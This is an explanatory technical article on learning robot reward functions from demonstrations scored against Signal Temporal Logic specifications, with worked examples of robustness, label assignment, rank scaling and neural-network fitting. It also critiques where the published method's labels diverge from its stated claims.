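# Learning reward functions by regression from demonstrations and specifications: neural networks and Gaussian processes

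## Rewards, demonstrations and temporal logic specifications

A reward function assigns a number to each state a robot can be in, and the robot learns by trial and error to behave so that the numbers add up to a high total. Engineers usually write this function by hand, but they can also fit it to data by regression. To do so, they record a few attempts at the task, specify in a formal language what an attempt must achieve or avoid, and run a program that scores the recordings against those specifications. The scores become numeric labels on the recorded states. A regression model, either a fully connected neural network or a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), then extends the labels to states that appear in no recording.

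Aniruddh Puranic, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Stefanos Nikolaidis, at the University of Southern California, developed this combination in a series of papers from 2020 onwards. They use Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language that engineers also use to design and verify systems that combine software with physical machinery.

### An arm, a cube and a reward

In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube from a table and place it at a target position. We can use this task to introduce the vocabulary.

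The state s is a list of numbers describing the situation at one instant, such as the joint angles and the positions of the gripper, the cube and the target. The action a is the command that the arm carries out next, such as a small movement of the gripper. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones (the Markov property). The states, actions, transition function and reward together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) that the arm chooses action a in state s. One attempt at the task under a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last state.

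The reward function R returns a number for a state, for a state and an action, or for a whole transition. Since the specifications in the 2023 experiments concern states only, the reward there is a function of the state alone. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, the discounted return of a trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm earns 1 at the moment the cube arrives and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Arriving at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and arriving at step 100 gives about 0.37, so discounting already favours speed without any separate term for it. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trying actions and observing the rewards, for a policy with the highest expected return.

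### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

The reward just described, 1 on arrival and 0 before, matches the task exactly but is close to useless for training. An arm that starts with random movements will almost never pick up the cube and put it in the right place, so it gets only zeros and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms that reward partial progress, and each term needs a weight.

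The weights cause much of the trouble. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) includes among its baselines a typical hand-written reward for an arm that must reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The reward is −c₁ times the distance to the goal plus c₂ times the summed distances to the obstacles. When the arm retreats from the goal and both obstacles at once, all three distances grow at roughly the same rate, so the reward changes by about 2c₂ − c₁ for each unit of retreat. If c₂ is more than half of c₁, the arm does best by backing away as far as its joints allow.

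Rewards for larger tasks need more terms, which gives more ways to get them wrong. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tested rewards on four tasks for a simulated humanoid, including one where it had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The benchmark's hand-written rewards largely failed. With Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes and revises the reward code, the humanoid got the package to the target, but by throwing it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at their rewards by trial and error, and still end up with redundant terms and with preferences that differ from those of the people they work for. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) adds that reward design gets harder when the person writing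 the reward has to capture the preferences of a domain expert who does not write rewards.

An alternative to learning the reward from data is to have a language model write it, which now works well on simple tasks. On twelve tabletop manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues found that both Eureka and their own system, which also uses video of the resulting behaviour, substantially outperformed the human-written rewards. Placing a cube on a table is much the same kind of task, so the case for learning a reward for it is weaker than it was in 2020. Lee and colleagues also object to learned rewards in general because they need curated data, rely on large models that are slow to evaluate in parallel simulators, and are hard to correct. The objection about size hardly applies to a network of two or three layers that takes a short list of numbers as input. The objection about correction is more serious,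 because an engineer can't fix a fitted function by finding and changing a line of code.

### Three uses of demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which a person or another agent attempts the task, successfully or not. With a robot arm, a person can move the arm through the task by hand or steer it with a joystick. Both methods record the robot's own states and actions, so there is no need to match human movements to robot movements.

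In the 2023 experiments, Puranic and colleagues used a trained agent instead of people to generate five demonstrations for each task. They trained the agent on a dense reward written by an expert, and four of its five demonstrations of the cube task succeeded. This is convenient, but it means that someone had already written a usable reward for every task in the paper. The experiments therefore test whether a few imperfect demonstrations and a short specification can replace that reward, but not whether the method works for tasks where nobody can write one.

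The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a model to output the action that the demonstrator took in each state. It needs no reward. However, Puranic (2024) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, that a demonstration describes the desired behaviour only from one starting configuration and under one set of disturbances, and that a policy derived from it may act unsafely under others. If every recording starts with the cube on the left, the copied policy has little information about what to do when the cube is on the right.

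Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, or at least likely. A typical algorithm proposes a reward, solves the MDP to find how an agent would behave under it, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. The problem is ambiguous because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, and so fits any demonstration perfectly. Maximum-entropy versions of IRL resolve the ambiguity by choosing the most random policy among those that fit the demonstrations. They treat a demonstrator's mistakes as noise around good behaviour, which works if the mistakes are occasional and there are many demonstrations.

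Regression on labelled states skips the inner loop. The data are pairs (s, r), or triples (s, a, r) if the reward depends on the action, and ordinary supervised learning fits a function f that predicts r from the state, or from the state and action. Fitting f does not require solving a decision problem or knowing the transition function. Reinforcement learning then learns a policy using f as the reward.

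Puranic's reward inference does take less computation than maximum causal entropy IRL, but some of the gap in the published times must come from its using fewer demonstrations. On an 8 × 8 FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid, Puranic reports an average of 13.18 seconds for IRL with 800 demonstrations and 3.11 seconds for his method with 5. His method needs no regression on a grid this small because it can store a reward for each cell. On a 5 × 5 grid, the times were 3.77 seconds for IRL and 2.62 seconds for his method.

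Regression needs labels, and demonstrations do not contain any. A recording of the arm includes joint angles, positions and commands, but no reward values, such as 0.4 for the moment of grasping and 0.9 for the moment of release. IRL does not need these labels because it assumes that the demonstrator was doing roughly the right thing. In this method, the labels come from specifications, which are written, formally checkable statements of what the behaviour must achieve or avoid. For skills that are hard to describe formally, such as tying a surgical knot, the dissertation uses human ratings instead. A trajectory's score under a specification is called specification feedback when it is used as a training signal.

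This approach gives failed demonstrations bad scores and uses them as evidence of what to avoid, whereas most IRL methods discard them or rely on good demonstrations outnumbering them. However, an IRL algorithm repeatedly checks whether an agent that maximises the current reward would behave like the demonstrator. Regression has no such check, so it can reproduce every label accurately and still produce a reward function whose best policy is not what anyone wanted. Puranic describes his method as more of a heuristic compared with IRL's analytical solvers, and warns that if the specifications do not match the task, the agent will still learn to satisfy them.

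### Signal Temporal Logic

STL is a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time. A signal can be anything measured repeatedly during an attempt, such as the distance between the cube and an obstacle. The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality that is true or false at a single instant, such as "the distance is at least 3". Larger formulas combine predicates using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. G φ, read "always φ", is true if φ holds at every step of a stated interval. F φ, read "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at one or more steps of the interval. Another operator expresses "until". In a driving experiment in Puranic's dissertation, the instruction to keep clear of obstacles becomes G[0,T](d_obs ≥ 3), where d_obs is the distance to the nearest obstacle and T is the length of the demonstration.

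Li and colleagues argued against STL for robot learning because every "always" and "eventually" needs a time interval. A robot putting a beer in the fridge must open the door, put the bottle on a shelf and close the door, but the designer may not care how many seconds each step takes. A badly chosen limit could make a feasible task impossible. They developed a similar logic, Truncated Linear Temporal Logic, in which time limits are optional. In STL, setting the interval to the whole length of the recording, as the driving formula does, avoids most of the problem.

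True or false would be a poor training signal, since it gives the same answer to a near miss and a disaster. Robustness is the number saying by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. A few rules are enough to compute it:

- For a predicate, robustness is the margin. "Distance at least 3" scores the distance minus 3.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
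- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the steps in its interval.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over those steps.

"Always" joins the conditions at all time steps with "and", and "eventually" joins them with "or", so they follow the same rules as those connectives. Li and colleagues give a two-step example with the formula "eventually s is below 10" and the signal [11, 5]. The margins are −1 and 5. The robustness is the larger margin, 5, so the trajectory satisfies the formula.

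As an example, a cube moves five steps across a table with an obstacle at (4, 4) and a target at (7, 2). Distance here is the sideways distance plus the lengthways distance, which keeps the arithmetic easy and is the measure the dissertation uses on its grids. The avoidance formula is "always stay at least 3 from the obstacle" and the goal formula is "eventually come within 0.5 of the target".

| Step | Cube position | Distance to obstacle | Avoidance margin (distance − 3) | Distance to target | Goal margin (0.5 − distance) |
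|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 8 | 5 | 9 | −8.5 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 7 | −6.5 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | (6, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | (7, 2) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The avoidance formula's score is the smallest number in its column, 1, at step 2. The goal formula's score is the largest in its column, 0.5, at step 4. The trajectory satisfies both formulas. If the designer joins them with "and", the joint score is the smaller of the two scores, 0.5.

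Suppose the cube had cut the corner and passed through (4, 2) at step 2. Its distance to the obstacle would be 2 and the margin −1. The avoidance score would drop from 1 to −1, however well the cube did at the other four steps. The goal score would stay at 0.5, and the joint score would be −1. Most people would want a safety rule to work this way, with a single violation deciding the result.

The score also depends on the choice of formula. If the cube had reached the target at step 3 and slid 2 units past it at step 4, the score for "eventually within 0.5" would still be 0.5. A designer who wants the cube to stay at the target has to write "eventually always within 0.5". The score is then −1.5, because every stretch of steps that runs to the end includes the slide.

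Minimum and maximum also discard a lot of information. In the table, moving the cube further from the obstacle at step 0 does not change the score, which comes from step 2. The result is a single score for the whole trajectory, but regression needs a reward label for each state, so a separate set of rules is needed to divide the score among the five states.

Robustness can also be used directly as the reward, without demonstrations or regression. Li and colleagues trained arms this way, and in simulation the arms learned faster than with hand-written rewards and satisfied the formulas better. The second result is less surprising than the first, because satisfaction was measured by robustness, which those arms had been trained to maximise. But the score depends on the whole trajectory, so it arrives only when the attempt is over. The main cube specification of the 2023 paper requires only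 that the cube eventually be close to its target, and includes nothing about reaching or grasping. Every attempt in which the arm fails to touch the cube therefore gets the same score, however close the arm came, because the distance from cube to target never changes. The demonstrations contain the missing steps. Puranic describes the specifications as supplying the "what to do" and the demonstrations the "how to do it".

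### Origin of the method

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis scored and ranked demonstrations in discrete worlds in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, which they presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2020 and published in the proceedings in 2021. Their October 2021 journal paper, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, extended the method to continuous states and unpredictable environments. Regression matters in continuous states because two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) added a way to infer from the demonstrations which specifications take priority, a ranking that users previously had to supply. The 2023 apprenticeship-learning paper by Puranic and colleagues, presented at a robotics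 conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2024, models the reward with either a fully connected network or a Gaussian process and refits it as the policy trains. Puranic's May 2024 dissertation brings the series together and explains the labelling and regression in detail.

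## Turning demonstrations and specification scores into reward labels

In chapter 3 of his dissertation, Puranic turns the robustness scores of whole demonstrations into labels for single states in four steps. He weights the specifications by importance, adds up each demonstration's weighted scores, spreads the total over the recorded states, and multiplies the result by the demonstration's rank among the others. Working through the steps by hand reveals several cases where the labels differ from the dissertation's description.

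### Weighting the specifications

Puranic distinguishes hard specifications, which concern safety, from soft ones, which concern performance. A hard specification usually has the form "always φ", for example "always stay inside the workspace". Reaching the goal in few steps is a soft one. The user arranges all of them in a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from more important specifications to less important ones and never form a loop. The weight of a specification φ is

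w(φ) = |Φ| − |ancestor(φ)|

where |Φ| is the number of specifications and |ancestor(φ)| is the number of specifications from which a path of arrows leads to φ.

In one of the dissertation's grid tasks, the robot must avoid obstacles, reach the goal, and reach it quickly, in that order of importance. These three specifications form a chain and have 0, 1 and 2 ancestors respectively, so their weights are 3, 2 and 1. Softmax then raises e to the power of each weight and divides by the sum of the results, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Puranic also allows dividing the weights by their sum, which would give 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167 and put less weight on avoiding obstacles.

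The scores need a common scale before they can be added. A car's speed might miss its limit by tens of miles per hour and its steering angle by only a degree or two, so the speed specification would dominate the sum. Puranic maps each robustness value into a fixed range, using either tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1, or a function made of straight segments. This requires knowing roughly how large each score can get. Both tanh(3) and tanh(5) are above 0.99, so margins of 3 and 5 metres count as practically the same unless the designer first divides them by a suitable scale. *Video2STL* (2026), in which a vision-language model generates the specifications for a robot, includes such a divisor for each formula and then takes an unweighted average.

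The wording of a specification can also make its score useless. The dissertation writes "reach the goal as fast as possible" as F[0,T](t ≤ T_goal), where F means "eventually", t is the time step and T_goal is a time limit. Taken literally, this formula gives every recording the same robustness, because "eventually" is scored at its best moment, which is always the start, where t is 0. With "always" instead, longer recordings would score lower. The speed scores in the example below assume that version.

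### Inferring the priorities

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical with many specifications. PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning), the algorithm in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, infers the graph from the scores. For each demonstration, PeGLearn compares every pair of specifications. If their scores differ by at least a small threshold, it draws an arrow from the higher-scoring specification to the lower-scoring one, with the difference as its weight. It then averages these weights over all demonstrations. If a pair has arrows in both directions, PeGLearn subtracts the smaller weight from the larger and keeps the difference if it still reaches the threshold.

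Suppose one driver scores 0.9 on safety and 0.4 on speed, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. The first driver's graph has an arrow of weight 0.5 from safety to speed, and the second driver's has an arrow of weight 0.2 from speed to safety. Averaged over the two graphs, these weights become 0.25 and 0.10, so the final graph has an arrow of weight 0.15 from safety to speed. This is also the difference between the average safety score, 0.70, and the average speed score, 0.55. Apart from the effect of the threshold, the final weight always equals the difference in average scores, so PeGLearn in effect ranks specifications by how well the demonstrators satisfied them on average.

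That guess is sensible if the demonstrators' performance reflects what they care about, which the paper assumes. It goes wrong when an important rule is hard to follow. If every driver keeps to the speed limit but passes too close to parked cars, the speed limit gets the larger weight. This made little difference in the grid experiments. Puranic reports that when moves went astray 20% of the time, 80% of 100 trials succeeded with inferred graphs and 81% with hand-drawn ones.

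The paper also proves that if one demonstration scores at least as high as another on every specification, its total score is at least as high too. This is true for any non-negative weights, so the theorem doesn't help with the harder comparison between a demonstration that is fast but unsafe and one that is slow but safe.

### Adding up the scores

A demonstration's total is the weighted sum of its scores:

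r_ξ = w(φ₁)·ρ₁ + w(φ₂)·ρ₂ + … + w(φₙ)·ρₙ

where ξ is the demonstration and ρᵢ is its normalised robustness under specification i. The table applies the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to four invented recordings of the grid task.

| Recording | Avoid obstacles | Reach the goal | Be quick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and successful | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Clips an obstacle, then arrives quickly | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
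| Safe, with narrow margins | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Safe, but never arrives | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

The recording that clips an obstacle breaks a hard rule, so it is a bad demonstration in Puranic's terms. He states that bad demonstrations have negative robustness and hence a negative cumulative reward. The score for the broken rule is negative, but the weighted total is −0.133 + 0.220 + 0.081, or about +0.17. If the two soft rules have equal scores, the total is negative only when the violation is more than half as large as either score.

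Having more than one hard rule can make this worse. The driving task in the dissertation has two, avoiding obstacles and staying on the road, and neither is an ancestor of the other. If the time limit comes last in the graph, softmax gives each hard rule a weight of 0.458. A car that violates the obstacle rule by 0.2 but scores 0.9 on everything else then gets a total of +0.40, mostly because it stayed on the road.

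The totals also determine how the demonstrations rank. In the table, the recording that clips an obstacle outranks the safe one with narrow margins, although Puranic writes in the dissertation that good demonstrations always rank above bad ones. He later acknowledges that such misranking can happen and relies on the reinforcement learning stage to compensate. At each step, his algorithm adds to the learned reward the robustness of the trajectory so far under every hard specification, and it ends the episode at the first hard violation. This should keep the policy away from obstacles as long as the monitor runs. But the labels don't change, so a regression model that fits them accurately will return a positive reward at the obstacle. Labelling the violating state with the score of the broken rule alone, −0.2 here, would avoid this problem.

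### Spreading the total over the states

In a good demonstration with L steps, the label of the state at step l is

r(s_l) = (l/L) · r_ξ

For the safe and successful ten-step recording, the labels rise evenly from 0.08 to 0.81. In a bad demonstration, each violating state gets the full total r_ξ as its label and every other state gets 0. Puranic gives the other states 0 because they may be harmless and may also occur in good demonstrations.

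The ramp assumes that later states in a good recording are better than earlier ones, which does not follow from the specifications. The five-step cube example in the previous section had avoidance margins of 5, 3, 1, 2 and 2, so its robustness was 1. A ramp on that score gives labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The third state, which is closest to the obstacle, gets a higher label than the two safer states before it.

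In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) score short stretches of a trajectory instead of the whole, because the robustness of a whole trajectory influences all its states equally. For a formula "always φ" or "eventually φ", the reward at step t is the robustness of φ itself, computed from step t to the end of the stretch. For the cube, this gives avoidance rewards of 5, 3, 1, 2 and 2, with the lowest at the closest approach. They used stretches of 15 steps to balance a pole on a cart and 100 steps to fly a simulated quadrotor. With the pole, their agent learned to balance for longer than one trained on the usual reward, and the difference appeared early in training.

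However, local scores only help when the quantity in the formula changes, and the distance from cube to target does not change while the arm is still reaching. The ramp rises throughout the reach and the grasp because the demonstrator was getting closer to success, even though no formula measures that progress. This is the demonstrations' main contribution to the labels, and it probably explains why such a crude rule works.

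The ramp rises at every time step, though, even when the demonstrator pauses or otherwise makes no progress. If the safe recording passes through the same state at steps 3 and 7, that state gets labels of 0.24 and 0.56, and a least-squares fit will give it a reward near 0.40. All the labels on this recording are also positive, so a policy can collect more reward by lingering.

Puranic's definitions don't cover recordings that are safe but unsuccessful. A good demonstration satisfies every specification and a bad one violates a hard specification, so a demonstration in which the robot avoids all obstacles but never arrives is neither. The algorithm in Puranic and colleagues' original paper treats a demonstration as good if it satisfies the hard specifications, even if it fails others. The dissertation seems to do the same, since it counts six of eight driving demonstrations as good although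 four of the eight were slow. Under this rule, the labels for the last recording in the table fall from −0.02 to −0.17 over ten steps, getting worse as the robot nears the goal. If the robot stopped one cell short, that cell gets the lowest label in the recording. Such recordings do occur in the experiments, since one of the five demonstrations for the larger FrozenLake grid was incomplete.

Penalising only the violating states also requires finding them. This is easy for "always stay 3 units from obstacles", because each step can be checked on its own. But the dissertation also allows hard specifications such as "keep returning to this region", and if a patrolling robot stops returning, no single state violates the rule.

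### Scaling by rank

Next, Puranic sorts the demonstrations by their totals and multiplies each one's labels by its rank, with the largest rank for the best. On a grid, he then adds up the labels that each cell has received from all m demonstrations and normalises the result:

R(s) = rank(ξ₁)·r_ξ₁(s) + … + rank(ξₘ)·r_ξₘ(s)

The four recordings in the table have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. After scaling, the recording that clipped the obstacle cell gives that cell a label of 0.50. The best recording gives the goal a label of 3.22, but the one with narrow margins gives it only 0.20. Scaling by rank therefore widens the gap between the unsafe recording and the safe one below it.

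Even when the signs are right, scaling by rank weakens penalties relative to rewards. The worst demonstration has rank 1, so its penalty stays the same while the best demonstration's rewards grow by a factor of m. With eight demonstrations, as in the driving task, the penalty shrinks to an eighth of its former size relative to those rewards. Scaling can also reverse the order of two penalties. If the two worst demonstrations have totals of −0.5 and −0.3, scaling by rank gives −0.5 and −0.6, so the milder violation gets the larger penalty. This contradicts the dissertation's claim that rewards never decrease from worse demonstrations to better ones.

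How much this matters depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the violation. On a 5 × 5 grid with one good and one bad demonstration, the penalty at the obstacle was so large that the safe cells and the goal appeared to have similar rewards in the plot. With two demonstrations, ranking can at most halve the relative size of a penalty. The imbalance is more of a concern with larger sets. Multiplying only the positive labels by rank would not fix it, because the rewards would still outgrow the penalties. Penalties would need their own ranking, with the largest multiplier for the worst violation.

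In continuous spaces, Puranic combines the scaled labels into one dataset and fits a regression to it. This slightly changes what the reward means. On a grid, a cell that five good demonstrations cross gets the sum of their five labels. A regression with squared error gives the cell roughly their average, so agreement among demonstrators no longer raises the reward.

### Random transitions

When actions sometimes fail, a robot that copies a demonstration may not end up where the demonstrator did. If each action goes astray with probability p, the chance of reproducing all L states is (1 − p)^(L−1). Puranic divides the total by this probability:

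r̂_ξ = r_ξ / (1 − p)^(L−1)

The expected reward for attempting the whole demonstration then equals the original total. The idea is that a less reliable robot needs a stronger incentive to return to the demonstrated path. Each label is (1 − p) · (l/L) · r̂_ξ. States the robot could have reached through another action get p/(N − 1) times the label, where N is the number of actions.

For p = 0.2 and ten steps, the divisor is 0.134, so the total grows by a factor of 7.5. The last label of the safe and successful recording becomes 4.8 instead of 0.81, and with four actions the neighbouring states get 0.32 each. The factor is about 56,000 for 50 steps and about 3.9 billion for 100 steps, which a robot that acts twenty times per second records in five seconds.

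The correction also favours slow demonstrations. Two extra steps raise every label by a factor of 1.56 if the total stays the same. In the chain of three specifications, being quick has a weight of only 0.090, which is rarely enough to offset this increase.

Puranic caps the reward at a large value, R_max, in all his experiments, for numerical reasons and to keep the plots simple. The cap keeps the labels from growing too large but can flatten the ramp. In a 50-step recording with a total of 0.81, even the first label is about 720, so a cap of 100, for example, would give every state the same label. Leaving out the correction for long recordings, or applying it over a few steps at a time, would make more sense.

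Puranic notes that the share given to neighbouring states can mislabel them. An obstacle next to a good path can get a positive label, and a safe cell next to a violation can get a negative one. To correct this, he again relies on monitoring hard specifications during reinforcement learning, or on more demonstrations.

### Sampling around each state

On a grid, a program can list the states that the robot could have reached by accident. With continuous states and actions there are infinitely many, so Puranic samples a fixed number of them from a Gaussian distribution around each recorded state, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance, which here is the ordinary distance divided by σ, determines how probable each sampled point is. This probability replaces the transition probability in the formulas above.

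In the driving task, Puranic drew 20 points around each state, with σ = 0.03. The state has eight components, including position, heading and speed, so a typical point lies about 0.03 × √8, or 0.08, from the recorded state. The workspace measures 30 by 25 units, so the samples form a thin tube around each recorded path and leave nearly all of the space unlabelled. For this reason, he then fitted a neural network to the samples. He also tried values of σ up to 0.3 and between 2 and 30 samples per state.

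The extra points make the dataset up to 30 times larger but contain no new information about the task, because each of their labels is a scaled copy of an existing one. Using one σ for every component is also questionable, since an error of 0.03 can have very different consequences in heading than in position.

### Rewards that depend on history

Puranic and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on what happened earlier as well as on the present state. The labels fit this description, because a state's label depends on the robustness of the whole recording and on the step at which the state occurred. But regression then turns the labels into a function of the present state alone, which is Markovian because it returns the same number however the robot reached that state.

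Suppose a robot must visit A before B, and a corridor leads to B. In one recording, the robot reaches the corridor after visiting A, and the corridor is labeled +0.6. In another, the robot skips A, and the corridor is labeled −0.4. With squared error, the best prediction for a state is the average of its labels, so f(corridor) = 0.1 in both cases. A bigger network or more recordings would not help, since the model receives the same input either way. The inputs have to include something that distinguishes the two cases, such as a flag for whether the robot has visited A. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) make the general point in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that a reward function over states and actions alone cannot capture a task that depends on history.

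This is harmless for many tasks in the dissertation. For example, whether a car is too close to an obstacle depends only on where it is now. For tasks with several goals, Puranic tracks history outside the reward function. For every possible order of the goals, he trains a separate policy for each leg of the route, and he then keeps the route that best satisfies the soft specifications. With k goals there are k! orders, so the method works for two or three goals but not for ten.

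Another option is to give the model a short window of recent states. *Video2STL* scores its short-range specifications over such a window. It leaves out any specification that spans more time than the window and tracks progress on those separately. A window works for a rule such as "slow down within two seconds", but it can miss a robot's visit to A, which may have happened several minutes earlier.

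A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and changes state when certain events occur, such as the robot picking up a key. Its state u records only the part of the history that affects the reward. Given u and the environment's state s, the reward does not depend on earlier history, so it is Markovian again and standard reinforcement learning applies. In the corridor example, the machine needs to record only whether the robot has visited A.

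In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build reward machines automatically from STL formulas. Time limits make this difficult. For "return to the centre within 30 steps", the machine must track how long ago the obligation began. They therefore convert the formula into an automaton with a clock and keep a list of open obligations, each with its own clock reading. This list becomes part of the policy's input. A policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

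Bozkurt and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In the easier task, a position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. They compared their reward-machine policies with policies that received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and with a recurrent network that can learn what to remember. On the easier task, the reward-machine policies quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the alternatives were competitive in only one environment. On the harder task, the reward-machine policies stayed at or near the optimum, while the alternatives did much worse. Better memory may account for only part of the difference, because the alternatives were trained on robustness and the reward-machine policies on the reward machines'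 own rewards.

Unlike labelled demonstrations, a reward machine represents the order and timing of events exactly, but it doesn't use demonstrations, so it can't supply a step that the formula leaves out, such as grasping the cube. Its memory can also fill up, since Bozkurt and colleagues limit the list of obligations to 50 entries and discard new ones once it is full. Puranic objects to an earlier method that combined demonstrations with an automaton because its state space grows exponentially with the number and length of the specifications. He presents the fixed size of his own state space as an advantage, but it stays fixed because it doesn't represent history. A designer who needs history could add the machine's state as an input to the regression and fit f(s, u) instead of f(s). Each demonstrated state would then carry a label for the stage of the task at which it occurred.

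### Scores from people

*Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* uses human ratings in place of robustness, collected by asking several questions about each demonstration. Using these ratings as scores assumes that the difference between 1 and 2 is the same as the difference between 4 and 5. A scale from 1 to 5 also has no negative values, so someone has to decide which rating counts as a violation. The ratings still apply to whole demonstrations, so the ramp still has to divide them among states.

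Regression can avoid the ramp by adjusting f until the sum f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(s_L) matches the trajectory's score, so there is no need to invent a target for each state. With exact scores for every trajectory, *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020) recovered state rewards identical to the true ones this way. The results were worse without scores.

A 5 × 5 grid has 25 unknown rewards, and each scored trajectory supplies only one equation. Without further assumptions, the equations have a unique solution only if there are at least 25 trajectories and their visits to the cells differ enough. Puranic used three demonstrations on a grid of that size. The ramp replaces the missing equations with an assumption about progress, which is reasonable if demonstrations are hard to collect and the assumption is roughly right.

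Several methods allow for the fact that people do not give exact scores. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people sort short segments into several classes, from bad to good. The model predicts a reward for each state and action, sums these with discounting, and rescales the sums to between 0 and 1 before comparing them with the ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) assumes only that a trajectory in a higher class has a higher return. It takes one trajectory from each class and trains the model to put them in the right order, so the distances between classes do not matter. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats the ratings as both categories and numbers and learns how to weight the two treatments. In six environments, this worked better than using either treatment alone with a fixed weight.

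### Scores from added noise

Making a policy worse on purpose can also produce scores, without people or specifications. An earlier method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random action, and assumes that noisier trajectories are worse, which ranks the trajectories but doesn't score them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, extend this idea to regression. They first use adversarial IRL to learn a policy and an initial estimate of the reward. They then add different amounts of noise to the policy and score the resulting trajectories with the estimated reward. Individual scores are unreliable, so they fit an S-shaped curve of score against noise level. They train a new reward model so that its summed reward over each trajectory matches the curve's value at that trajectory's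 noise level.

A simulator can turn a few demonstrations into as many scored trajectories as there is time to run, which largely solves the shortage of equations. But the scores measure the amount of noise, which is a poor guide to safety. A random movement in open space does almost no harm, while the same movement next to an obstacle can ruin the attempt, yet the curve gives both trajectories the same score. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identify this weakness themselves in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*. They add that random noise produces only a limited range of bad behaviour. Adding noise to a good driver's steering, for example, does not resemble confidently taking the wrong exit. When they degraded trajectories systematically instead, the learned rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as before.

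## Fitting the reward with a fully connected network

Once the recorded states have labels, fitting the reward is an ordinary regression problem. The labels tightly constrain a fully connected network's output on those states, but the policy will spend much of its training in states between and beyond them. The network must return a reward for these states too, although the labels hardly constrain its output there.

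### The network as a function

The network takes the numbers that describe a state and returns one number, the reward. With two hidden layers, it computes

f(s) = w₃ · g(W₂ g(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where s is the state vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, w₃ is a vector of weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants called biases. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The activation function g then transforms each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive sums on and replaces negative ones with zero. Without g, the layers would collapse into a single linear function, which could not give both ends of a road a higher reward than the middle. The last layer has no activation, so the reward can take any value.

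Training looks for weights and biases that make the mean squared error small:

L = (1/n) · [(f(s₁) − r₁)² + … + (f(sₙ) − rₙ)²]

Gradient descent computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces L. For the last bias, b₃, the derivative is twice the average error. If the predictions are 0.1 too high on average and the step size is 0.05, b₃ falls by 0.01. The chain rule gives the derivatives for the earlier layers.

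Squared error weights all labels equally, which is a problem for safety rules. In a bad demonstration only the violating states get a penalty, so penalties are rare. Suppose 5 labels out of 1,000 are −0.2 and the network returns 0 at all five. This adds only 0.0002 to L, less than a tenth of what an error of 0.05 on every label would add. A network can therefore fit well on average and still predict no penalty at any obstacle. Giving penalties a larger weight in the loss would be a simple remedy.

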